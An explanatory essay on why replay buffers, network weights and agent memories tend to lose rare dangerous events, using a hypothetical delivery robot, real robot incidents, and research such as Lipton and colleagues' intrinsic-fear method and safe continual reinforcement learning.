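# How learning systems keep rare life-threatening events that frequency-based memory would lose

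## What is frequency-based memory, and which events does it put at risk?

Frequency-based memory keeps information in proportion to how often it occurs or how often the system uses it. Many artificial learning systems work at least partly this way, and so, roughly, do people. Suppose a delivery robot, early in its working life, stops a few centimetres short of a child who has run out between two parked cars. It then makes 100,000 uneventful trips. If its memory favours whatever recurs, the encounter with the child will be one of the first things it loses, even though nothing else in its record came so close to a death.

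The robot is imaginary, and 100,000 trips is a lot for one machine. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* reports more than 10 million deliveries and more than 3,000 robots, or a few thousand trips each, but a fleet that pools its experience would reach 100,000 quickly. Near misses, events that come close to causing harm but do not, do happen. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reported that a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old girl who had fallen in a crosswalk. Her father says the car nearly ran her over; Waymo says it would not have hit her. People can therefore disagree about which events count as near misses, and a system can protect a near miss in memory only if a person or program has recognised it as one.

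### Where a learning system keeps its past

A learning system can store its past in its network weights, a replay buffer or a written long-term memory. The weights are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. Training changes them a little at a time. The encounter with the child is stored as slight changes to many weights, and every later trip changes the same weights again. A replay buffer stores past experiences, from which a learning agent draws samples for training. It keeps the encounter as a separate record, which stays intact unless it is deleted. A written long-term memory is a collection of notes in ordinary language. Agents that run on a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) save these notes and search them when a task seems to require it.

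The replay buffer is used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent is in a state (for the robot, its sensor readings of the street), takes an action (brake, turn, go on) and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Its value estimate is a prediction of how much reward it will collect from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the customary letters s, a and r for state, action and reward, π for the policy, V or Q for value, and γ for the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay.

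Many methods learn from the temporal-difference error, or TD error: the gap between the agent's value estimate and the estimate implied by the reward and state that followed. In symbols,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. Say the robot's value estimate for a quiet street is 10. It moves forward, gets no reward, and there is a child in front of it, a state with an estimate of −50. With γ at 0.99 the TD error is 0 − 49.5 − 10, or −59.5, and training lowers the estimate for the quiet street by some fraction of that.

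### What decides whether an item stays

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a replay buffer to train a deep network to play seven Atari games from the screen image. After every step, their program stored a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then drew a minibatch, a random sample of 32 stored records, and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error on them. The buffer kept the most recent million frames, and new records overwrote old ones. Fujita (2025), in *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, still describes the typical buffer as a first-in, first-out queue of fixed size. Records are therefore removed by age, and whether the network ever trains on a given record depends partly on chance. In Fujita's small simulations, with a buffer of 20 records and minibatches of 4, random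 sampling occasionally drew some records more than ten times and missed others altogether.

The rule doesn't depend on frequency, yet the buffer still ends up holding mostly common events. New records of red lights replace the old ones that drop out, while nothing replaces the record of the child. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) starts from the observation that uniform sampling then replays records at the rate at which the agent first met them. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their buffer didn't distinguish important records from the rest. They also set every negative reward to −1 during training, because scores varied so much from game to game. A robot trained this way would get the same penalty for scraping a kerb as for hitting a child.

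Some newer buffers for training language models are stricter about age. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes a buffer that by default discards stored attempts at a task that are more than 10 training steps old. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in which each record's priority decays with age, and the record with the lowest priority is dropped when the buffer is full.

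Once a record has left the buffer, what the system learned from it can remain only in the weights. These are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning when it trains on data that no longer contains it. McCloskey and Cohen gave the classic demonstration in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits, then taught it to add two. After a single round on the twos, the network could no longer do the ones properly. Both tasks used the same weights, so training on the twos changed weights needed for the ones, and nothing in the procedure restored them. In a companion experiment on lists of paired items, the network learned both old and new material when they were mixed in the same training. One reason a buffer helps is that it allows this mixing, but only for records it still holds. The network retains an item if later training keeps including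 it or happens not to disturb it.

Notes in a written memory do not blur like this, but the system may delete them or fail to find them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, sort the deletion rules into those that go by age, those that go by use and those that go by some judgement of importance. A rule that goes by use may delete the least frequently used note, or the least recently used one. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts a rule from an earlier system, MemoryBank, that combines use and time. Each note has a retention score

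R = e^(−t/S),

in which t is the number of days since the system last used the note and S is the note's strength. S starts at 1 and goes up by 1 with every retrieval, which also sets t back to zero. When R falls below a threshold, the system drops the note. A note that the system never retrieves is under 1% after five days.

In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), the strength of a note depends on scores for importance, confirmation and emotional salience as well as on use, so a warning about a child could in principle outlast a note about parking. But the system must first give the warning a high score. Even a note that stays on a disk for years is useless if the search never finds it. Hu and colleagues also warn that a system can lose outliers when it merges similar notes into a general lesson.

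### Rare is not the same as dangerous

A rare high-stakes event has a very low chance of happening on any step or trip, but causes a very large or irreversible loss when it does. Neither property implies the other. The robot may meet a brass band on the pavement once in its life, harmlessly, while it meets dangerous moving traffic on every trip. A memory that follows frequency copes well with traffic because the practice never stops. The events at risk are those with a low chance and a high loss. Frequency reflects only the chance, so a rule that only counts occurrences treats the child the same way as the brass band.

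Rarity also depends on whose experience is counted. If a near miss like the robot's happens once in 100,000 trips, most individual robots will never have one, but a company whose robots have made 10 million trips should have had about a hundred. An event's base rate is how often it occurs in the real stream of experience, before anyone resamples the data.

### Forgotten, or never met?

A system that has never met a danger is different from one that has forgotten it, but the two failures can look alike from the outside. In October 2026, a Starship delivery robot drove onto a junction in Tallinn, apparently against a red light, and collided with a city bus. The bus driver braked hard, passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), the company said its robots had crossed that junction more than 4,000 times without trouble.

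In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the company's chief operating officer attributes the incident to darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from where the robot stood, and a malfunctioning light sensor. If the company's account is right, the robot misread a combination of conditions that it had perhaps never faced before. Nothing in that account suggests that the robot, like the imaginary one, had learned about this danger and then forgotten it.

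Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 look like clearer cases of a danger the robots had never met. A Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares delivery robots to self-driving cars that run into "edge cases", situations that developers and simulators have not yet modelled. Coco said this was its first incident of the kind in more than a million miles of deliveries, and partly blamed a remote operator. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Going by the companies' accounts, there was no lesson about glass shelters to forget until these crashes.

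Forgetting a danger and never having encountered it also need different remedies. If a system has never encountered a danger, better retention won't help, and engineers need better sensors, wider simulation or a more cautious default. An investigator can call a failure forgetting only after showing that the system once handled the danger properly.

### Why memory follows frequency at all

Designers build memory around frequency because it usually works. A system tends to need again what it needed often in the past, and human memory seems to exploit this regularity too. A robot that has used the same ramp 500 times will probably use it tomorrow. Forgetting also helps when conditions change. If the city moves a crossing, remembering the old route becomes harmful. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) makes this argument for language-model agents, whose goals and surroundings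 shift over time. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) similarly concludes from research on human memory and neural networks that an effective memory has to be selective about what it keeps.

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* lists three problems with an agent memory that never forgets: irrelevant notes dilute the search results, storage grows, and old notes crowd out recent ones. Storage looks like the least serious. The paper gives a figure of roughly 3 kilobytes for the numerical index of each note, so a million notes would need about 3 gigabytes, which an ordinary phone can hold. Dilution and crowding are more serious because a language model can read only so much text at once, and every useless note takes up space that a useful one could have used.

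In reinforcement learning, training time is limited, and each old record in a minibatch takes the place of a new one. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) tested this trade-off on 14 Atari games. In a buffer of one million records, the oldest came from the policy as it was 250,000 training updates earlier. Larger buffers consistently improved scores, but making the oldest data more recent generally improved them too. *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a mathematical model of learning and found that either too much or too little memory can slow an agent's learning.

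On that evidence, discarding old experience is reasonable. However, the Atari results measure game scores, and a player who loses a game can start another. Hu and colleagues point to an exception for knowledge that a system seldom uses but needs for a correct decision. A least-recently-used rule may well delete such knowledge. They report that where storage is cheap, many memory systems avoid deleting certain memories outright.

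## Why does keeping what is frequent lose what is rare and dangerous?

A first-in, first-out buffer can lose the delivery robot's near miss within days. Suppose the robot stores ten records a second and each trip takes half an hour. It then stores 18,000 records a trip, so a buffer of one million records holds roughly the last 55 trips. By the 60th trip after the child ran out, the buffer has overwritten every record of the encounter, and the robot still has more than 99,900 trips to make.

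A replay buffer usually holds one million experiences. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) note in *Endpoint Replay* that widely used reinforcement-learning programs still follow the early Atari work, including its buffer size.

### How many dangerous events a buffer holds

Call the number of records N, and the chance that any one step is a dangerous event p. On average the buffer holds Np dangerous events. It holds none only if N steps in a row went by without one, and the chance of that is

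(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np).

If N is 1,000,000 and p is 1 in 100,000, the buffer holds about 10 dangerous events, and the chance that it holds none is about 1 in 22,000. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a Pong-playing agent still attempted catastrophic actions at about that rate (1 in 100,000) per frame after training. Each training update draws 32 records, so a dangerous one turns up about once every 3,125 updates. An agent that trains once every four steps makes 250,000 updates while a record is in the buffer, so it will draw each dangerous record about eight times before losing it.

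If the training works, the agent learns to avoid the danger, and p falls to 1 in 10 million. After another million steps have replaced the old records, the buffer holds 0.1 dangerous events on average, and about 90% of the time it holds none. Over a long run, the agent trains on a dangerous record about once every 312,500 updates.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, but real dangers come in bursts. A child in the road might fill 30 consecutive records. The same number of dangerous records then comes from fewer separate encounters, so the buffer has no dangerous records in it more often than the formula predicts.

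Pooling experience from many robots in one buffer would not raise the average number of dangerous records it holds, which would still be Np. If 3,000 robots fed the buffer, they would meet 3,000 times as many children as one robot does, but also 3,000 times as many empty pavements, and they would overwrite a million records in about half a minute.

### Sampling the whole history

An obvious fix is to stop discarding records by age. Reservoir sampling does this by keeping a uniform random sample of everything the agent has experienced. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) implements it by giving each new record a random number and keeping the records with the highest numbers. After t steps, every record, old or new, has the same chance, N/t, of being in a buffer that holds N records.

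Suppose an agent met ten dangerous events early on and has met none since. After 100 million steps, each event has a 1 in 100 chance of being in a one-million-step reservoir buffer, so the buffer holds 0.1 of them on average. A first-in, first-out buffer would hold none, so the reservoir removes the bias towards recent events but not the bias towards frequent ones. On average, it holds events at the rate they occurred, which here is 1 in 10 million steps. With unlimited storage, the buffer would keep all ten events, but the agent would still draw one of them only about every 312,500 updates.

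In a driving simulator, Isele and Cosgun trained a network on 2,000 experiences of turning right at a junction and then 25,000 of crossing a six-lane intersection, so right turns make up about 7% of a uniform sample of that history. They compared the reservoir with a coverage rule, which spreads its records over as many different situations as possible by replacing those with the most close neighbours. The coverage rule kept more right turns, and the network stayed better at them, while the two rules did about equally well on the crossing. When every task got the same amount of training, though, the reservoir did slightly better. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, also concluded that no available method works in all situations.

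A reservoir also breaks up sequences. The robot learned to lower its estimate for a quiet street because the next state, with a child in it, had a value of −50. If the buffer keeps that step but drops the ones that followed, no stored record holds the second estimate at −50, and it can drift towards the values of similar-looking streets. Panahi and colleagues showed this problem in a simulated pinball game. They kept about 100 isolated records out of 1,000 and continued training a network on those alone. Its estimates for the states that came next diverged from the true values. A network trained on about 100 longer records, each starting where the previous one ended, learned the right values. To preserve a near miss, a system therefore also has to keep some of what came after it.

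### Frequent events also dominate the weights

Training a neural network usually means reducing an average loss,

L(θ) = Σ f_k L_k(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L_k is the average error on events of kind k, and f_k is the share of the training data that those events make up. Each kind of event pulls on the weights in proportion to its share.

In an extreme case, the robot's network cannot distinguish an empty gap between parked cars, with a true value of 10, from a gap with a child about to run out, with a true value of −50, so it must give both the same estimate. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is 10 − 60f, where f is the share of gaps that hide a child. If f is 1 in 100,000, the estimate is 9.9994, almost the value of an empty gap. If half of the training records showed a child, it would be −20. Real networks can usually distinguish more situations, but they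 use many of the same weights for all of them.

Daley, Hickert and Amato (2021), in *Stratified Experience Replay*, call this effect multiplicity bias. They start from the older form of Q-learning, which keeps a table with a separate value for every pair of state and action. The average correction to one entry is

α Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) δ,

where α is the learning rate, δ is the TD error, and the sum runs over the possible next states. When a network replaces the table and trains on uniform draws from a buffer, the average change to the weights from the same pair is

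α Pr(s, a) Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) δ ∇Q(s, a; θ).

The last term, the gradient, gives the direction in which each weight should move. The added factor Pr(s, a), the frequency of the pair, works like a lower learning rate for rare events. A rare entry in a table also gets few corrections, but it stays the same between them. In a network, any common event can move the weights that the rare one depends on. Daley and colleagues derived the result for a buffer of unlimited size and a fixed policy, so neither lack of space nor the age of the records can explain it.

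The formula includes the TD error as well as frequency, so a rare event that the network predicts very badly can outweigh many common ones that it predicts well. This advantage shrinks as the network learns about the danger, because its error on the event falls. Once the network has learned the danger well, the event again counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

Daley and colleagues proposed to cancel the bias by sampling in two stages: first drawing one of the distinct state–action pairs in the buffer, each with equal chance, and then drawing one of the outcomes recorded for that pair. Agents learned significantly faster this way in two small grid games. The gains were modest on 11 Atari games, where a poster by Daley and colleagues gives average scores between 93% and 108% of those from uniform sampling, with six games above 100% and five below. They suggest this is because the agent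 meets most state–action pairs no more than once in games with rich images, which leaves few exact repeats to correct for. The same would apply to a delivery robot, whose camera hardly ever records the same picture twice. To correct for frequency, the robot's program would have to treat 10,000 different pictures of empty pavement as the same event.

Language models learn from data that is just as lopsided. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that web-scale training text follows a steep power law, in which most pieces of knowledge appear rarely. They also warn that current evaluation practices hide rare but consequential failures.

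### Pruning costs most on unusual examples

Engineers often shrink a network to fit on a phone or a robot. One method, pruning, sets a fraction of the weights to zero, commonly those already closest to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. With 90% of the weights set to zero, average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 72.60%.

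The losses were very uneven. For 637 classes, accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes at the significance threshold Hooker and colleagues used. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. They also examined the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed, about 10% of the test set. The unpruned networks classified only about 40% of a sample of these correctly. People who inspected the images found that 20% had wrong or inadequate labels, against 9% of other images, and that more of them showed several objects. Some of what pruning loses is therefore unimportant noise.

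Storing every weight with fewer digits, which engineers call quantization, did less damage. The most aggressive version affected 119 classes.

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of rarity more directly in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, which pruned networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays. Average performance held up until about 60% of the weights were gone. For each disease, they recorded the level of pruning at which performance first dropped by a fifth. Performance tended to drop earlier for diseases that were rarer in the training data, with rank correlations of 0.61 in one collection of X-rays and 0.93 in the other (1 would mean that ranking the diseases by frequency and by pruning level gave the same order).

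Holste and colleagues tried only one way of choosing which weights to remove. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) compares four, on two types of network and on both X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray data, 44,625 training images showed no disease and 88 showed pneumomediastinum, which is air trapped in the middle of the chest. With all four methods, performance on rare classes generally fell earlier and further than on common ones. The method that keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive did the least harm. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network sees common diseases so often that it builds many overlapping ways of recognising them, but few for rare ones. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

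In text classifiers, by contrast, pruning affects common classes as well as rare ones. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) tested eight pruning methods on four collections of text and found that pruned and unpruned networks classified some texts differently in both kinds of class. These texts tended to be longer and harder to read, and many were among those with the most influence on what the network learned. An example can therefore be rare even when its class is common. An engineer might count the child between the parked cars as a "pedestrian", a very common class, but a picture of a child half hidden and a few centimetres away is unusual. The network could get worse at recognising such cases while its accuracy for pedestrians as a whole stayed high.

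### Successful avoidance removes the evidence

A danger and a brass band are both rare events, but learning about a danger changes how often the robot meets it, because the point of learning is to meet the danger less. Learning about brass bands has no such effect.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting loop. It defines danger states as states from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. An untrained agent enters these states often, so its buffer contains many examples and it learns to avoid them. It then adds almost no new examples. With the figures used above, a buffer that held ten dangerous events when avoidance began holds about five after half a million steps and 0.1 after a million. Training continues on safe experience alone, and nothing counteracts a change in the weights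 that makes the danger look acceptable again. If such a change occurs, the agent returns to the danger, suffers the catastrophe, and has new examples to learn from.

A larger penalty doesn't stop an agent from forgetting catastrophes and repeating them. Lipton and colleagues point out that once the catastrophic records have left the buffer, their penalty no longer enters the training. Drawing uniformly from all past experience doesn't help either, because the states that the agent now avoids make up a shrinking share of that history. To illustrate the problem, Lipton and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to.

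A robot that finds a convenient ramp uses it more, so it stores more records of the ramp and learns it better. But the better the robot avoids a danger, the fewer records of that danger it stores. Frequency-based retention therefore favors lessons about what to seek over lessons about what to avoid.

The argument applies only to agents with shared weights, because an agent with a separate table entry for each state would keep its estimate of a danger however long it stayed away. Even with shared weights, an agent may keep its estimate if later training happens not to disturb it. Only experiments can show how often trained agents return to a danger.

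### Ranking memories by expected loss

A system with limited space has to rank its memories. A frequency rule ranks each memory by the chance that the system will need it. An expected-loss rule multiplies that chance by the loss the memory would avert if needed. The two rules can rank the same memories in opposite orders, as these invented figures for the robot show.

| Memory | Chance of need per trip | Loss averted when needed | Expected loss averted per trip |
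|---|---|---|---|
| A convenient ramp | 1 in 2 | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| A child running out between parked cars | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000,000 | $50 |
| A brass band on the pavement | 1 in 100,000 | $0.10 | $0.000001 |

The ramp ranks first by frequency, occurring 50,000 times as often as the child or the brass band, which tie for last. Ranking by expected loss instead puts the child first, at 1,000 times the ramp's value, while the brass band is worth almost nothing. The $5 million figure doesn't have to be accurate, because the child outranks the ramp as long as the memory averts a loss of more than $5,000.

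The expected-loss rule is harder to apply than the frequency rule, which needs only a counter. The system must estimate how bad the event would have been, which is hard for a near miss because the harm never happened. It must also estimate how much difference the memory makes. If an emergency brake would stop the robot in 99% of such encounters anyway, the memory averts only 1% of the loss, or $50,000, which in this example still ranks it above the ramp.

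The chance of a near miss is hard to estimate. One near miss in 100,000 trips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 4 million (a 95% confidence interval). That uncertainty hardly matters here, because even at the lowest rate, remembering the child is worth about $1.25 a trip. Avoidance is a bigger problem. If the robot has learned to stay off streets lined with parked cars, its recent records will show no near misses, and a program that estimates the chance from those records will get zero. Multiplying zero by $5 million gives the memory no value, so the program deletes it. The program needs to estimate how often the robot would meet the danger if it had forgotten the lesson, and it can't do that from the robot's own recent experience.

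Size of loss alone is a poor basis for choosing what to keep. Isele and Cosgun also tried keeping the experiences with the largest total reward or penalty, and their network still forgot junctions it had learned earlier. They think this rule kept the rewarded moments and dropped the steps that led up to them. If a program records every penalty as −1, as the early Atari program did, an expected-loss rule can rank penalties only by frequency.

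## Do trained agents forget dangers they have learned to avoid?

Some trained agents do forget dangers they have learned to avoid, at least in small simulated worlds. Lipton and colleagues first demonstrated this in a paper published in 2016 and revised in 2018. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the type of agent behind the early Atari results. A DQN estimates a value, Q, for every available action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally acts at random to keep exploring.

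### Falling off the same hill

Lipton and colleagues designed a task called Adventure Seeker to expose the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes upwards to the right. The player's position, s, runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and each episode (one attempt at the game) starts between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to s. If the player goes past either edge, it falls and the episode ends. The only penalty for falling is the loss of all later reward.

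A player that starts in the middle and always moves right lasts about 50 turns and collects about 37 points. One that climbs to 0.9 and turns back whenever it gets higher earns about 0.9 points a turn for as long as the game goes on, and the noise will almost never carry it over the edge. The solution is therefore to move right below a threshold and left above it.

The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold policy. As training continued, it alternated between that policy and one that moved right from every position, which always ends in a fall. In every run, the number of falls per turn soon levelled off and stayed constant despite further training. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which increases with height everywhere except at the very edge. Once records of falls become rare, the remaining records show only that climbing increases the reward.

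They found a similar pattern in Cart-Pole, a much older test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent earns one point for every time step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN again settled at a constant rate of failure, typically with 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes in a run.

Adventure Seeker is better evidence of forgetting than Cart-Pole, because the agent visibly adopted the safe policy and then abandoned it. A steady failure rate in Cart-Pole could also come from an agent that never learned to balance well enough.

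Both networks were small, with a single layer of 128 hidden units, and the agent observed only one number in Adventure Seeker and four in Cart-Pole. A small network has few spare weights, so the things it learns may interfere with each other more than they would in a large one. But the task was too easy for its difficulty to explain the falls. Lipton and colleagues write that "even an infant could grasp the gist" of the solution.

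### Forgetting, or something else?

An agent that hasn't forgotten a danger can still repeat a catastrophe, possibly because it is exploring. A DQN is an off-policy learner, meaning it estimates the reward it would get if it always took the best action from now on, even though it sometimes acts at random. In a well-known textbook example, an off-policy agent learns to walk along the edge of a cliff because that is the shortest route, and a random step occasionally sends it over. An on-policy learner estimates the reward from its actual behavior, including the random steps, so it learns to keep away from the edge. Testing an on-policy agent therefore helps to separate forgetting from the effects of exploration.

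Exploration probably does not explain the falls in Adventure Seeker, because one random move shifts the player by only about a hundredth of the hill. The replay buffer cannot fully explain them either, because the DQN kept falling both when it learned from a buffer and when it learned online, from each experience as it arrived.

*Trial without Error* tested an on-policy agent. It played Pong and was trained with A3C, which adjusts the policy directly and has no replay buffer. The researchers defined a catastrophe as the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in ordinary Pong. A separate program blocked these moves and penalized the agent for trying them, so the researchers could count attempts. They then switched off the agent's learning, its random choice of actions, or both.

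| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, following the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Even when the agent always took its most probable action, with no randomness, it attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in 13 while it was still learning. The attempts stopped completely only when its weights stopped changing. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that its network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. At the upper end of that range, the agent will soon try the action again.

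The chance of a higher reward does not explain the result either. In a companion experiment, nobody blocked the agent, but each catastrophe brought a penalty larger than the most it could earn in an episode. Its catastrophe rate in Pong and Road Runner still did not appear to be heading for zero. The same was true in Space Invaders, although the program there cut every penalty to −1, so the reward from a catastrophe could have outweighed the penalty.

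These results are good evidence that continued learning brings old mistakes back. They don't prove that a shortage of dangerous examples is the cause, because weights can also drift when training is unstable for other reasons. To find out, researchers would have to keep training the same agent with a steady supply of dangerous examples and see whether the mistakes stop.

### Little evidence from larger agents

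Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of Adventure Seeker, or a comparable test in a large modern agent. The closest later studies measure how agents forget things other than rare dangers.

In *Memory-efficient Reinforcement Learning with Value-based Knowledge Consolidation*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2023) looked for forgetting within a single task. They used Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They picked one state at random and, over 100,000 steps of training, recorded which of the three possible actions a DQN rated highest in that state. With a buffer of 32 records, the agent kept forgetting the best action and relearning it. With 10,000 records, it forgot much less. Lan and colleagues think researchers have paid little attention to forgetting within one task because large buffers mask it.

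A large buffer probably wouldn't help as much with dangers. A Mountain Car agent keeps passing through similar states, but an agent that successfully avoids a danger stops getting new examples of it.

The remedy that Lan and colleagues propose might help more. The program keeps an older copy of the network and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the current network departs from it:

L = L_DQN + λ E[Σ_a (Q(s, a) − Q_old(s, a))²],

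where L_DQN is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the simplest version, the states s in the second term don't have to be real. The program makes them up, drawing each number at random from between the lowest and highest values the agent has seen so far. With this penalty and a buffer of 32 records, the Mountain Car agent held on to the best action.

On Adventure Seeker, made-up states would include positions near the edge long after the agent had stopped going there. But the program replaces the older copy with the current network at regular intervals, so the network could still drift slowly. The method also depends on the state being a short list of numbers. A delivery robot sees camera images, and random pixels wouldn't look like a street. For very large state spaces, Lan and colleagues use real states instead, which presumably makes the method depend again on where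 the agent has been.

The closest recent work on safety is *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026). They trained a simulated two-legged cheetah and a four-legged ant to run without breaking a speed limit. Every million steps, each robot lost some of its legs or got them back. In a third task, a robot arm had to push buttons and close drawers without tipping a coffee mug. They measured forgetting as the drop in reward when a robot returned to a condition it had met before, divided by the reward it had gained through training.

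On the cheetah, PPO, a standard method, scored 0.242 for forgetting and had a speeding cost of about 7,400. CPO, which builds the speed limit into its learning rule, reduced the cost to about 500, but its forgetting rose to 0.588. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), a precursor to this study, had similarly found that CPO forgot more than a method designed to prevent forgetting, while that method earned more reward by ignoring safety.

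Coursey and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between keeping to safety limits and avoiding forgetting, but their results don't show it consistently. On the cheetah, a different safety method, CPPO-PID, had a cost of about 580 and forgot no more than PPO. On the ant, both CPPO-PID and a third safety method, PPO-Lag, forgot slightly less than PPO.

Safe EWC, one of the paper's own methods, did well on both safety and forgetting with the cheetah. It subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier conditions. Its safety cost was about 390 and its forgetting was 0.180. But with the coffee mug, it completed only 14% of its tasks, while PPO completed 89%.

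The forgetting score counts only lost reward or lost success, so none of these figures shows whether a robot forgot the speed limit itself. The robots also had plenty of practice with the limit, because earning reward by running fast constantly encouraged them to exceed it. Coursey and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether an agent that keeps adapting will reliably remember its safety constraints, and the evidence still supports that assessment ten years after Adventure Seeker.

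### How intrinsic fear works

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues propose a second network whose only task is to recognise danger. They call the method intrinsic fear because the penalty comes from the agent's program rather than the environment. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) is a more recent study of such signals.

The method needs a catastrophe detector, a rule that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened. This is easy in the two toy tasks, because every failure ends the episode. When the detector fires, the program adds the last few states to a list of danger states. The number of states it adds is called the fear radius. It adds all earlier states of the episode to a list of safe states. In the published procedure, the program never removes states from these lists, so a danger state recorded at the start of training is still there at the end.

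After each turn, the program trains both networks. The second, the fear model, learns to rate a state's danger with a number d between 0 and 1. Half the states in each of its minibatches come from the danger list and half are safe, however rare danger has become in the agent's real experience, so the model will tend to overstate the true probability of a catastrophe.

The DQN still trains on an ordinary replay buffer, but with a different target for its value estimates:

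y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′).

The first two terms are the usual target, which assumes the agent takes the best action a′ in the next state. The last term subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a fear factor λ. If the step ends in a catastrophe, there is no next action to value, and the target is r − λ.

Suppose the delivery robot is about to pass a gap between parked cars. It gets no reward for the step, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, and γ is 0.99, so the ordinary target is 9.9. If the fear model's danger estimate is 0.8 and the fear factor is 40, the target drops to −22.1. The robot gets this correction without hitting anyone and with no record of a collision in its replay buffer. Lipton and colleagues compare the idea to a parent who scolds a child for running around with a knife, so the child learns without stabbing somebody.

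With intrinsic fear, the DQN's weights still drift and the policy still moves towards the danger, but the fear signal pushes it back before the catastrophe. The fear radius therefore has to be long enough for the agent to turn round. Five steps were enough in Adventure Seeker. In Cart-Pole, with the same radius, some agents ran for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, while others kept failing. In the unsuccessful runs, Lipton and colleagues found that the fear model signalled danger exactly five moves before each failure, when the pole could no longer be saved. In the better runs its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which they suspect gave the agent a more gradual warning.

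Lipton and colleagues therefore lengthened the radius to 20 steps. For a robot that stores ten records a second, this would cover the last two seconds before a collision, or about three metres at walking pace. But early in training, every Cart-Pole episode lasted fewer than 20 steps, so every state the agent knew went on the danger list, and training broke down. They solved this by raising the fear factor gradually over the first million steps.

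### Results on the toy tasks and on Atari

On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. On Cart-Pole, agents with a fear model also did far better than the plain DQNs. This is strong evidence that the method works on the problem Lipton and colleagues built to show why it was needed.

Even so, the agents had to fall several times before they learned to avoid falling. A delivery robot can't be allowed to hit a dozen children while it learns, so its danger states would have to come from simulation or near misses. A detector that fires only on actual harm would not register a near miss with a child, and the states leading up to it would be stored as safe.

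The revised study adds three Atari games. It counts every lost life as a catastrophe and uses a fear radius of five and a fear factor of 0.5. The agents with fear scored higher than the plain DQN in all three games. The improvement was large in Asteroids, where the player must avoid colliding with rocks. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, while the agent with fear learned to cross.

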